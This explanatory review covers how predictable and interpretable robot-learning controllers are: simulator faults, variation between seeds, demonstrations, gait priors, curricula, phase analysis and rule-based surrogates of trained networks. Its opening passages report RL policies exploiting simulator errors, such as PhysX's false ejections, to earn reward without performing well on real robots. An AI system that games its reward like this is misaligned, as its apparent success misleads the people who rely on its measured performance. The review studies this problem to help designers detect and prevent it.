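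Zhou and colleagues audited finished policies that had not learned to trigger this fault, and it mostly hurt their performance. Of one policy's 44 failures on five container tasks, 40 contained a false ejection. But so did 19 of its successful episodes, and on the can task a thrown can sometimes landed back in the basket. If a policy were learning by RL in this engine, such a success would earn the full reward and make the preceding actions more likely. A reward for an object's height or speed would make the fault even easier to exploit.

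Recent papers on robot hands offer general warnings and remedies more often than detailed cases. *ConCent* (2026) says that RL in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts, producing policies that fail on the real robot. The Go2 policy that exploited simulator errors when its joint limits were removed is a measured example from legged robots. To prevent such exploitation, *ConCent* records one real demonstration, adjusts the shape of the simulated object until its motion matches the recording, and extracts the order in which contacts occur. Training then explores only movements that follow this order. This excludes some unrealistic contacts, but it would also exclude a better method that makes contact in a different order.

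*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* relies less on the simulator, using the policy trained there only for the finger motions that fasten nuts and drive screws. A person then steers the real robot while that policy moves the fingers, and a new policy learns from the recorded data, including touch readings. The fingers' basic motion still comes from trial and error, but the final controller no longer counts as learned from scratch.

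Domain randomisation also helps, but not with a fault that every randomised copy shares, such as PhysX's threshold. It also affects which solution training finds. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) notes that it produces an average solution, resilient to variation but not tailored to the particular robot.

Running the finished policy in a second physics engine would expose some of these faults. Zhou and colleagues simulated the can at 300 resting positions in its basket. The can was thrown from 91 per cent of these positions in PhysX, and from 5 per cent in another engine, MuJoCo, at its default settings.

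How accurately a simulator predicts the robot's next movements may be a poor guide to how good the policies trained in it will be. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested 19 neural-network simulators of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Those with lower prediction error one and eight steps ahead tended to produce policies that walked worse. Running an existing good policy inside each simulator ranked them better, although this was a secondary analysis and the main tests were inconclusive. The paper judged walking in a separate physics model, not on hardware. Prediction error probably misleads because training leads a new policy into the simulator's worst errors, while the average error mostly reflects ordinary movements.

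### The same training with a different seed

The random seed can determine whether a policy learns the task at all. In the Lego study, each condition had ten runs with different starting weights. With the original algorithm, only a few of the ten had learned to grasp after a million interactions. Most of the from-scratch runs on the peg task described earlier also stalled.

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues could not get a widely used algorithm to learn any of several robot-hand tasks, even after considerable tuning. They suggested that the algorithm's sensitivity to settings and random seeds might be the reason, citing *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by Henderson and colleagues (2018). Researchers still cite that paper as a warning about comparisons based on a few runs.

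These results concern the return, which is a single number for each run. To foresee a grasp, a designer needs to know whether different runs learn the same strategy, which the return doesn't show. Two Dactyl policies with identical speed and drop risk would have identical returns even if one always pinched with the index finger and the other with the little finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw almost no instability in training, but the scores could have been stable while the favoured finger varied from run to run.

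*SLIM* (2025) is a rare report of visible differences between seeds. Its robot has four legs and an arm on its back, and when it stopped walking it sometimes shook violently before settling. The team trained the walking policy with ten seeds and kept three of the best, which shook less and stood more steadily. The shaking was common enough on the real robot to need a remedy but rarely appeared in simulation, so simulated return alone would probably have been a poor way to choose seeds. The comparison would be more informative if the paper gave the ten returns.

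Repeating the training is nevertheless the most direct way to predict what it will produce. If ten runs all find the same strategy, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 matching runs, that limit falls to 5 per cent. With only one run it is 95 per cent, so designers can predict almost nothing about the next run from a single trained hand.

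To count strategies, researchers need to define when two are the same. For robot hands, contact records would be a good basis. Researchers could compare how often each finger touches the object, which fingers oppose the thumb and the order in which fingers let go. Zhou and colleagues note that success rates alone can hide such differences, which is why the RoboEval benchmark also measures behaviour.

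### Demonstrations

Showing the robot what to do is the most obvious way to steer it. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The four tasks were moving a ball to a target, turning a pen, opening a door and hammering in a nail. The team collected 25 demonstrations of each task. For three of the tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset performed them.

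Training has two stages. The policy first learns to reproduce the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state. This usually isn't enough to succeed, because small errors soon take the hand into states that the demonstrations don't cover. RL then improves the policy, with an extra term in each update that pulls it towards the demonstrations. In round k, this term has the weight

w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A,

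where A is the largest advantage in the current batch. The factor 0.95ᵏ makes the pull fade. By round 52, when the ball task reached 90 per cent success, it had fallen to about 7 per cent of its starting value. The demonstrations thus determine where the search begins, and the reward increasingly determines where it ends.

The saving in practice time was large:

| Task | With demonstrations (hours) | From scratch, detailed reward (hours) |
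|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 5.8 | 98 |
| Use a hammer | 6.1 | 50 |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16 |
| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 |

These are the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90 per cent success. Policies trained with demonstrations needed only a reward for completing the task. Without demonstrations, that reward produced no learning on the first three tasks.

The demonstrations also changed how the hand moved. The policies trained from scratch held the hammer in an unnatural grasp, opened the door with an odd use of the wrist, and picked up the ball with a finger position that Rajeswaran and colleagues call "socially unacceptable". The policies trained with demonstrations looked much more human and coped better when the object's mass and size changed. This robustness matters more for prediction than the human-like movement does, because it lets a designer use a few tests to forecast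 behaviour with a slightly different object.

The comparison doesn't show that human movement caused this robustness, because the two groups had different rewards as well as different starting points, and the detailed reward may have encouraged fragile methods. The evidence about naturalness consists of pictures and video, and all the results come from simulation.

The pen task is an exception. Human demonstrations were hard to collect because a person in virtual reality couldn't feel the pen, so the team took demonstrations from a policy that RL had already trained with a carefully designed reward. Human style therefore can't explain the time saved on this task. Successful examples seem to help the search even if no person produced them, but they will also pass on whatever peculiar habits the first policy had.

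Designers can copy where people touch objects without copying their whole movements. The system mentioned earlier, from *Learning Dexterous Grasping with Object-Centric Visual Affordances* (Mandikal and Grauman, 2020), rewarded a hand for touching objects where people do, using a model that predicts those places from an image. Its policy learned faster and grasped new objects better. This type of steering makes the place of contact more predictable but leaves the hand's posture to training.

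### Rewards for resembling recorded motion

Adversarial motion priors, a method introduced in 2021 for animated characters, steer a policy towards a style of movement without making it follow any particular recording. Designers train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish short snippets of recorded motion from snippets of the policy's own motion. The policy earns a style reward when its snippets score as recorded motion:

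reward = task reward + w × style reward

The discriminator continues to learn during training, so a crude imitation that earns a high score early on soon stops working.

The higher the weight w on the style reward, the more training favors motion like the recordings. Suppose a method that suits the robot's body earns 3 more task reward than the best human-like method but 2 less style reward. It has the higher total reward when w = 1, but the human-like method does when w = 2. A designer can therefore make human-like motion more likely by raising w, but the robot may then do worse at the task.

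Because the snippets are short, they mostly constrain how the body moves from moment to moment and leave the order of longer actions more open. A designer could reasonably expect the fingers to curl as they do in the recordings but still be unsure which finger will let go first. The recordings also have to be accurate and compatible with the task, as the handover experiments described earlier showed.

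### Symmetry and stepping rhythm

Designers can turn the left-right symmetry of most legged robots into a rule for the policy. Let M swap left and right in the robot's sensor readings, and let N swap them in its motor commands. A symmetric policy π satisfies

π(Ms) = Nπ(s)

for every state s. In the mirror image of a situation, it gives the mirror image of the command. Designers can build this rule into the network. Training on mirrored experience encourages symmetry but doesn't guarantee it.

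The exact rule makes behaviour more predictable. If the body and the ground are symmetric too, the designer can learn about right turns by testing left turns. The policy also can't have a general tendency to drift right, because a rightward drift in one situation implies a leftward drift in its mirror image.

The rule also means that when the robot stands in a perfectly symmetric pose (Ms = s), the command must be its own mirror image. In a simulator without noise, the left and right legs would then always move together, so the robot could bound or pronk but never start to walk or trot. A small push or random variation in the actions removes the problem. A designer who forgot this effect of the rule could mistake a bound for the gait that best suits the robot's body.

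The crawling hand, with its uneven steering, is too lopsided to use this rule.

Prescribing a stepping rhythm removes more freedom. Designers can give the policy a clock and assign each foot a part of the cycle to be on the ground. For a trot, one diagonal pair of feet gets the first half and the other pair gets the second. The reward penalises a foot for pressing on the ground when it should be in the air, or for sliding when it should be planted. The designers know the footfall order before training begins, and training finds the joint movements.

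*DiffContact* (2026) tested prescribed gaits on a 45 kg four-legged robot. One policy kept to a prescribed trot and another to a prescribed pace while following speed commands on a treadmill, and a third moved without a prescribed gait. The trotting policy also kept walking on a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.25, although it had trained only on values from 0.4 to 1.0. *DiffContact* trained its policies by calculating how each action would change the simulated motion, which differs from ordinary RL, so it mainly shows that a robot can keep a prescribed rhythm under realistic disturbances.

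Restricting a robot to one gait makes its rhythm predictable, but that rhythm may not suit the terrain. When Shafiee and colleagues restricted their robot to a trot, it failed to cross most gaps.

### Fewer ways to move the hand

A designer can also limit the postures that a hand can adopt. People's fingers tend to move together, so a few numbers describe most of the variation among recorded grasps. In the simplest version, the policy chooses the numbers c₁ to cₖ, and a fixed formula turns them into joint angles:

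q = q₀ + c₁e₁ + … + cₖeₖ

q₀ is the average posture, and each e is a pattern of joint movements found in the recordings, such as all the fingers closing together. With k = 2, every possible posture lies on a plane within the much larger space of joint angles. The designer can inspect the whole range of postures on that plane before training, which is impossible with 20 independent joints.

Dimou and colleagues' simulated hand used a compressed range of this kind to lift tools with ordinary power grasps. The restriction would be severe for turning an object in the fingers. Keeping three fingertips in place fixes nine coordinates, three for each fingertip. A hand with two adjustable numbers generally can't meet nine conditions while it lifts a fourth finger, so it can't gait. Soft fingertips would relax this a little, since they can stay in contact while the joints move slightly.

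The recorded patterns come from people holding objects and may not include the movement of one finger alone, so adding a few more adjustable numbers would not solve the problem. This kind of steering works best when designers already know what type of grasp the task needs.

### Starting points and training order

The earlier finger-gaiting experiment by Khandate's group succeeded only when training began from many different stable grasps. In *Sampling-based Exploration for Reinforcement Learning of Dexterous Manipulation*, Khandate, Shang and colleagues (2023) looked for better starting points. Their robot hand had five identical fingers and 15 joints, and it had to turn objects without support from the palm.

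Their method begins with a planner that builds a tree of states the hand can reach. The planner picks a random target state, finds the nearest state already in the tree, and tries random actions from there in the simulator. It keeps the result closest to the target, provided the hand is still holding the object a second later. After building a tree of 100,000 states, the team selected the paths that turned the object furthest and started RL episodes from states along them.

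Training from a single grasp failed again, even when the team started with no gravity and gradually increased it. With that change, the hand learned to turn the object as far as it could without breaking contact, then dropped it. The hand didn't gait even without gravity, so the risk of dropping the object can't be the only obstacle.

Starting from random stable grasps worked for simple shapes such as cubes and cylinders, but only the planned starting points worked for L-shaped and U-shaped objects. On the physical hand, the policies completed a median of 5 full turns of a cylinder and 1.5 turns of an L-shaped object before dropping the object.

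In effect, the planner finds a rough gait and RL turns it into a controller that can recover from errors. A designer can inspect the planned paths before training to see which gaits they contain. However, the rule for selecting paths favours large rotations, so finger gaiting is unsurprising. The trained policy can also depart from the paths, because training uses only their states and does not reward following them.

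The order of training can matter even when the final reward is the same. Ojaghi, Mir and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum is more influential than haptic feedback when learning object manipulation*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to lift a ball and rotate it with the palm facing down. They compared five curricula, each with 60 independent runs of 2,000 episodes. After the first 1,000 episodes, the reward could change:

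| First half | Second half |
|---|---|
| Lift | Lift and rotation |
| Rotation | Lift and rotation |
| Lift and rotation | Lift and rotation |
| Lift and rotation | Rotation |
| Lift and rotation | Lift |

The first three curricula ended with the same reward, but on average they produced different combinations of lifting and rotating. Rewarding both skills from the start led to better rotation than rewarding rotation alone and adding a reward for lifting later. In one version with touch sensing, a hand first trained only on rotation learned little about lifting once the reward for lifting began.

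This is direct evidence that the final reward doesn't determine the solution. A designer who knew everything about the second half of training would still have needed to know about the first to predict the solution. Designers can also use this result in practice, because changing the order requires no extra work, unlike collecting demonstrations.

Much longer training with more varied exploration might reduce the differences between the curricula. Performance levelled off within about 250 episodes of each phase, which suggests that unfinished learning doesn't fully explain the differences. But 2,000 episodes of ten seconds amount to less than six hours of practice, while Dactyl had about 100 years. The simulation also kept the ball close to a single plane, and the results measure how much the hand lifted and turned the ball, so they don't show whether the order of training changed which fingers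 the hand used.

### Human-like motion may only be more familiar

Some of these methods make a robot move more like a person, which can make it seem more predictable. People can probably guess what a human-like hand will do next because they have watched hands all their lives, but the guess can fail wherever the robot differs from a person. For example, someone who sees Dactyl hold a block between its thumb and two fingers may expect it to tighten its grip when the block starts to slip. But Dactyl had no touch readings, so it could respond to a slip only after the block or its fingertips had moved.

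An experiment could test whether human-like robot motion is more predictable or only more familiar to people. Researchers would train two policies to do the same task equally well, one with human demonstrations and one from scratch. They would show people the first half-second of each policy's movements and ask which finger will move next, or whether the hand will drop the object. They would also train a statistical model to make the same forecasts from joint angles and contacts, without any data about people. If the policy trained with demonstrations were easier to forecast for both the people and the model, its motion would be more regular. If it were easier only for the people, its advantage would be familiarity.

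Familiarity may still help people who work beside a robot and need to judge quickly where its hand is going, but it is less useful to an engineer who needs to know how often the hand will fail.

Copying people also leaves more of a robot's abilities unused as its body becomes less human. The Shadow hand's little finger moves more freely than a person's, and human demonstrations would teach the hand to use it less. People don't walk on their fingertips, so the crawling hand has no suitable human demonstrations to learn from. The six-fingered version of EPFL's symmetric hand can pinch with any of 15 pairs of fingers. If designers treated one finger as the thumb and trained the hand on human pinches, the recordings would cover at most five of those pairs.

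The designers could gradually reduce the influence of the recordings during training, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did with their demonstrations, and see whether the hand began to use the other ten. But by then the hand might be so practised at human pinches that random variation would rarely produce anything else.

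## Can a trained controller be summarised as phases or readable rules?

Steering can narrow down which grasp or gait the training finds, but the designer still has a network of perhaps several hundred thousand numbers. A short, accurate description of that network would make the controller easier to predict and inspect. To inspect the controller from outside, some researchers look for phases in the robot's motion, such as landing and pushing off. Others build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs and that a person can, at least in principle, read.

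### Ten phases of a simulated runner

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for phases in a controller for HalfCheetah, a standard simulated task in which a two-legged figure runs forwards as fast as it can in a vertical plane. At each step, the controller receives 17 numbers giving the body's height, tilt and speed and the angles and speeds of the joints, and it outputs torques for six joints. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units and no memory.

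The analysis uses five recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. A program called UMAP places the 5,000 recorded states on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar states close together. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges groups of nearby points. Yasui and colleagues tried every number of groups from 2 to 20 and kept the number for which the current group best predicted the next.

Their measure of predictability is conditional entropy. Let Nᵢ be the number of states in group i, N the total, and pᵢⱼ the share of states in group i that lead to group j at the next step. Then

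Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ and H = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N) Hᵢ.

Hᵢ is zero if group i always leads to the same group. If it leads to two groups equally often, Hᵢ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

The lowest H came from ten groups, which Yasui and colleagues treat as phases and number from 0 to 9. Phase 7 contains 251 states, of which 250 lead to phase 8 and one leads to phase 3:

H₇ = −(0.996 ln 0.996 + 0.004 ln 0.004) ≈ 0.03

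Of the 546 states in phase 5, 276 lead to phase 0 and 244 to phase 6. These two transitions contribute 0.345 and 0.360 to the entropy H₅, and a few rarer ones add 0.161, so H₅ is about 0.87. Over the whole transition table, H is about 0.42, compared with 2.30 if all ten phases were equally likely to come next.

The phases fit a recognisable stride. The runner is in the air in phase 0 and lands on its front leg in phase 1. It pulls its rear leg in during phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off again in phase 5. It then either returns to phase 0 or tips further back into phase 6, lands on its rear leg or both legs in phase 7, and rises through phases 8 and 9 before rejoining the main cycle. Yasui and colleagues describe this longer route as a sign of flexible control, but they also say it seems to happen when the runner fails to get back to phase 0, which sounds more like recovering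 from a stumble.

The table is more useful for predicting the next phase than a whole stride. Always guessing the most common next phase would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But if each transition depends only on the current phase, the chance of going through phases 0 to 5 in order is about 59 per cent.

### A simple model for each phase

The phases say when the runner does something but not how it chooses its torques. For that, Yasui and colleagues fitted an explainable boosting machine to the recorded states and actions in each phase. This model adds up one curve per input:

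torque = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₇(s₁₇)

Each curve shows how much one input, such as the body's height, raises or lowers the torque. In phase 0, height and vertical speed strongly influenced the joints, which makes sense for a runner about to land.

R², the share of the variation in torque that the model reproduces, ranged from 0.61 in phase 1 to 0.90 in phase 5. The typical error, √(1 − R²), was therefore about 62 per cent of the torque's standard deviation in phase 1 and about 32 per cent in phase 5. Yasui and colleagues attribute the poor fit in phase 1 to the sudden forces of ground contact, which smooth curves can't follow. They argue that the models still show which inputs matter, but they don't report what happens when the models control the runner.

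Phase 5 can lead to either phase 0 or phase 6. To study this split, they fitted one model to the states that led to phase 0 and another to those that led to phase 6. Pitch velocity, the speed at which the body tips forwards or backwards, contributed much more to the torques before phase 6 than before phase 0. They conclude that which phase the policy moves to depends on this velocity.

The evidence for a switch is incomplete. A body that is tipping quickly may land differently whatever torques the controller applies, so pitch velocity could affect which phase comes next through physics alone. Researchers could separate the two effects in the simulator by starting the runner from many phase 5 states and changing only the pitch velocity that the network receives, not the body's true velocity. If the next phase changed, the controller's response would be causing the switch.

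### Phases of the motion or of the network

Yasui and colleagues also conclude that the policy "internally acquires" a phase structure. Their data can't show this, because they clustered states of the body, which depend on the controller, the limbs and the ground together.

Almost any regular motion would produce similar clusters. In HalfCheetah, about 95 per cent of steps lead to a different phase, so each phase lasts roughly one step and the main cycle takes six. A controller that replayed the same six torque commands regardless of the runner's state could also settle into a motion with six groups of states in a fixed order, without representing a phase. The trained network has no memory, so between steps the runner's place in the stride must be stored in its posture and velocity. The network might still compute something like a phase at each step, but finding it would require examining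 the network's activity.

The number of phases is also uncertain. In May 2026, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, by the same three researchers, extended the method to two more simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. Over ten seeds, the original method found an average of 8.0 phases in HalfCheetah, give or take 1.8, so the ten phases reported earlier may partly reflect one run of the analysis. It found no consistent phases in Ant or Walker2D.

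One reason is that conditional entropy (H) is lower, and so counts as better, when the robot tends to stay in the same group from one time step to the next. If a very coarse analysis divided a slow stride into two halves, and the robot stayed in the same half in 95 per cent of time steps, H would be only 0.20. That is better than the 0.42 for HalfCheetah's ten phases, although the coarse analysis reveals much less about the motion.

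The new method groups steps by state, action, next state and next action together. It also replaces entropy with a score that favours leaving each phase for a single destination:

C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) max Pᵢⱼ, with the maximum taken over j ≠ i

Here wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i, and Pᵢᵢ is the chance of staying in that phase. A higher score means clearer phases, and the maximum is 1. The researchers stop adding phases once the gains become small. The average score rose from 0.17 with the original method to 0.46 on Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 on HalfCheetah, and from 0.007 to 0.023 on Walker2D.

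Walker2D's low score of 0.023 is hard to interpret because the formula penalises long phases twice. If every phase always led to the same next phase, Pᵢⱼ would equal 1 − Pᵢᵢ and the score would be (1 − Pᵢᵢ)². The score could therefore come from perfectly regular phases lasting six or seven steps each, or from shorter phases that don't always lead to the same next phase. The pictures are more useful to a designer because they show Walker2D dragging one leg almost like a rod while the other pulls in, kicks out and lands.

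### Copying a network into a decision tree

A surrogate is meant to reproduce the controller's commands, so researchers can check it by letting it control the robot. The simplest example is a decision tree. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a joint angle exceeds 0.3, and the results lead to a leaf that gives the command.

A tree fitted only to recordings of the network has the same weakness as a policy that only copies demonstrations, because its small errors take the robot into states that were not recorded. An older method called DAgger solves this by letting the tree control the robot and recording the states it reaches. It then computes the network's action in each of those states, adds the results to the data and fits the tree again.

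Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on this with a method called VIPER, which concentrates on states where a mistake would be expensive. Let V(s) be the return that the network expects from state s, and Q(s, a) the return if it first takes action a. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

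A wrong push loses little reward when a pole balanced on a cart is upright, but it loses all the remaining reward when the pole is about to fall, so the decision tree is trained more often on states where the pole is close to falling.

This made the trees much smaller. On a version of the video game Pong with seven numerical inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER needed only three nodes to balance a pole on a cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't give the best trade-off between size and performance.

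HalfCheetah required a much larger tree. Bastani and colleagues' tree had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, 96 per cent of the network's 4,189. About half the nodes are leaves, so the tree contains nearly 4,900 different commands. If the tree is balanced, an engineer can trace a single decision through about a dozen questions, which might help when investigating a particular fall. Understanding the whole tree is much harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that one can always compute the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that a person can't carry out a deep tree's computations unaided.

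A surrogate can also have faults that the network doesn't. In a simplified Pong game, a 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but an automatic check found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a question at the top, and showed that a longer paddle also removed the fault. Such a check is useful if the tree will replace the network, but if the network will stay in control, a fault in the tree only suggests where to test the network.

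### Four-legged gaits

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, applied surrogates to a simulated A1, the four-legged robot from the earlier energy experiments. They trained a separate network for each of four gaits (walk, trot, pace and bound), using about 205 hours of simulated experience per gait. They then trained three kinds of surrogate model to imitate each network, using only 10 minutes of simulated movement per gait.

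Copies trained with standard DAgger walked unsteadily, so Acero and Li let the network and the copy take turns choosing actions within each run. At first the network chose every action, but by the end it chose only one in eight. This gradually moved the robot towards the states the copy would reach alone.

The first model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The second was an explainable boosting machine, as in the HalfCheetah study, but with extra terms for pairs of inputs. The third used formulas that a program evolved from addition, subtraction, multiplication, powers, sines and the tanh function. Each formula-based policy had up to 90 terms.

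| Surrogate | R², over the four gaits | Driving the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 to 0.99 | Stable for full test runs |
| Explainable boosting | 0.96 to 0.99 | Stable for full test runs |
| Evolved formulas | 0.66 to 0.73 | At most a couple of gait cycles |

The best boosted copies earned slightly more reward than the networks, and over 10 per cent more for walking, usually because they tracked the commanded speed and turning rate better. The failure of the formulas gives reason to doubt the HalfCheetah phase models, most of which have an R² between 0.61 and 0.76. The comparison is rough because torque varies less within one phase than over a whole stride, so the same absolute error gives a lower R² within a phase.

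Acero and Li looked for the inputs that mattered most to each joint. In the gradient boosting models, this was usually the robot's previous action. At 50 commands a second, each command is likely to be close to the last one, so the previous action predicts the next well but does little to explain why the controller produced it.

The explainable boosting machines ranked the inputs differently, although both kinds of model had copied the same networks almost perfectly. A designer who read only one of the models could easily mistake its ranking for a fact about the network. To find out which inputs the network relies on, the designer would have to change them one at a time and watch the network's output.

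Some of the terms are quite readable. In the trot, for example, one term in the command to the front left hip depends on the hind right thigh. The term is close to zero unless the thigh's previous command and current position have opposite signs. When they do, it pushes the hip in the direction of the thigh's previous command. A designer could test whether the network really links these diagonally opposite legs this way.

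The designers had built the footfall order into the reward and given each network an input that tracked its progress through that order, so the gaits were known before the surrogates were built.

### Rules with slanted boundaries

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time. If the right command depends on the sum of an angle and a speed, the tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using tests that combine inputs, such as whether 0.2 × angle + 0.9 × speed exceeds 0.6. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the command instead of a constant.

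ORCAID first records the states the network visits, groups them and adds noise, so that the surrogate also learns from states slightly off the network's usual path. It builds the tree, then merges neighbouring regions where a single formula works nearly as well as two. Finally, it runs the surrogate as the controller and refits it on the states where its output differs most from the network's.

In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One example for this task ended with just two rules. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x and v are the car's scaled position and velocity. Three slanted boundaries determine which rule applies.

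Harder tasks needed many more numbers:

| Task | Inputs, outputs | ORCAID: size | ORCAID: share of network's return | Ordinary tree: size | Ordinary tree: share of network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2, 1 | 24 | 98% | 185 | 99% |
| Pendulum | 3, 1 | 59 | 92% | 1,625 | 93% |
| Hopper | 11, 3 | 720 | 89% | 4,238 | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | 17, 6 | 3,215 | 78% | 6,032 | 47% |

Size here is a rough count of the numbers and conditions in each model. Each result is the average of nine runs, using three surrogates for each of three trained networks.

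ORCAID's version of the HalfCheetah controller has 3,215 numbers, about 40 times fewer than the network's roughly 129,000. That is still a lot to read, and theimitation's return is over a fifth lower than the network's. The rules for a robot hand with 20 motors would probably be longer still. None of these surrogate studies tried a robot hand, and Acero and Li leave manipulation to future work.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used their rules to find weaknesses in the original networks. Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links, should move equally well when bent to the left or the right. They took a rule for one side, mirrored its conditions, and let it override the network whenever those conditions held. In 61 per cent of the tests on Swimmer, at least one mirrored rule significantly raised the return, by up to 4.2 per cent. This suggests that the networks had not fully learned the symmetry.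 The result is stronger evidence than a good fit because the test involved the network itself.

### When a close copy still falls over

The Hopper results show that a surrogate's average error can reveal little about it. Hopper is a one-legged robot that must keep its balance while hopping. Besides ORCAID and ordinary trees, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested two established methods, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist uses rules with linear formulas but tests one input at a time, while RuleFit adds up the effects of many rules in one formula.

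| Surrogate of Hopper | Mean squared error | Size | Share of network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubist | 0.046 | 850 | 86% |
| ORCAID | 0.051 | 720 | 89% |
| Ordinary tree | 0.056 | 4,238 | 17% |
| RuleFit | 0.077 | 287 | 85% |

The ordinary tree had only slightly more error than ORCAID, but the tree earned less than a fifth of the network's return. RuleFit had the largest error and the fewest numbers, yet it performed almost as well as Cubist. The tree may do badly because its commands jump from one constant to another when the robot's state moves between leaves, which could easily unbalance a hopping robot. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) similarly argues that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly if trees are poorly suited to what the network does.

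The timing of a surrogate's errors matters as well as their average size. Suppose a legged robot spends one time step in 20 making contact with the ground, and its commands vary equally during contact and between contacts. A surrogate that predicts the commands perfectly between contacts but explains none of their variation during contact would still have an R² of 0.95, about the same as the lowest of Acero and Li's boosted models. Those models were also tested as controllers and drove the robot successfully. The HalfCheetah phase models fit worst when the front foot lands, and nobody has reported testing them as controllers.

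Failures could plausibly start at contact, but Yasui and colleagues didn't trace any, so their results don't show that the runner's failures start in the poorly fitted phase. A useful report on a surrogate would give its error separately for the steps around each contact and for the last second before each fall.

### Rules learned without a network

Another way to get a readable controller is to learn the rules directly, which avoids the risk of misrepresenting a network. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves short lists of rules. It starts with 200 random lists, tests each one for five episodes, and makes new lists by combining and altering the best quarter. A list's score is its average return minus a penalty for each condition it contains. The program also keeps the best list of each length and type, which helps keep the search from narrowing too early to one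 approach.

A single rule was enough to balance a pole on a cart. The controller pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. It earned the maximum return of 500 after less than four seconds of computing. A neural network trained for comparison took 63 seconds to reach the same return and had over 30,000 parameters.

The program produced five rules for a version of Mountain Car with three possible actions:

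1. If the velocity is above 0, push right.
2. If the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
3. If the position is above 0.30, push right.
4. If the position is below 0.60, push left.
5. If the velocity is above −0.03, push right.

The controller uses the first rule whose conditions hold. The fifth can never apply, because whenever the first three don't, the position is at most 0.30 and the fourth applies. The third is practically redundant too. In the standard task, the car's speed can't exceed 0.07 and the episode ends at position 0.50, so the second rule applies first in almost every case. In effect, the rules push the car in the direction it is already moving.

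Similarly, only the second of the three rules for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, affects the behaviour. The first requires an input to be below −4, but in the standard task that input is the sine of an angle, which is never below −1. The third gives the same command as the default. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless describe each rule as a distinct part of the strategy.

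Because the rules are short, anyone can find these redundancies with a pencil in a few minutes, which would be hopeless with 9,757 nodes. The redundancies show that printing the rules doesn't guarantee that people, including the researchers who evolved them, will read them correctly.

The rules earned average returns of −88.7 on Mountain Car and −75.1 on Acrobot, compared with −108.2 and −94.2 for the neural networks. These tasks have two to six inputs and two or three possible commands. The crawling hand has 392 inputs and 20 continuous outputs, so success on the smaller tasks is weak evidence that evolution could find a short list of rules for a hand. A good short controller for a hand may not exist. The growth of ORCAID's rules between Mountain Car and HalfCheetah makes this a serious possibility.

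### Do the summaries help people predict?

Researchers usually judge readability by counting nodes, rules or numbers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also asked six language models to score surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. For Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and an ordinary tree 2.1. For HalfCheetah, the ordinary tree scored slightly higher, 3.0 to 2.6. The models were shown the rules but not how well the rules performed, and the paper leaves a survey of people to future work. A high score suggests that a description looks clear, but the description can still be wrong about the network or useless for predicting what it will do.

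None of the surrogate or phase studies described here compared how well people predict a robot's behaviour with and without the summary. HalfCheetah's branch after phase 5 would be a good first test. All participants would watch the same videos of the runner, but only half would also receive the phase diagram and the finding about pitch velocity. They would then watch new clips that stop in phase 5, with the pitch velocity displayed, and say which phase comes next. To show that the summary helps, the group given it would have to score higher than both the video-only group and the roughly 51 per cent that anyone could get by always answering phase 0.

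The test should also include clips in which the friction or the runner's weight has changed. People can learn a regular stride just by watching it, so a summary is most valuable if it helps them predict what the controller will do in conditions they haven't seen.

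## What can be read from inside the network?

Researchers can examine a controller's network with several methods. Attribution estimates how much each input contributes to a command. Probing tests whether a small model can recover a quantity, such as the size of a block, from the network's activity. Intervention means changing that activity while the robot runs and recording what happens to its movement.

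### Three operations on toy networks

The simplest attribution method measures how much the output would change if an input rose slightly. This fails once the output has reached a limit. Suppose a controller sets a motor command to twice the tilt of the body, up to a maximum of 1. At a tilt of 2, a slight change doesn't affect the command, so the tilt looks irrelevant even though it produced the whole command.

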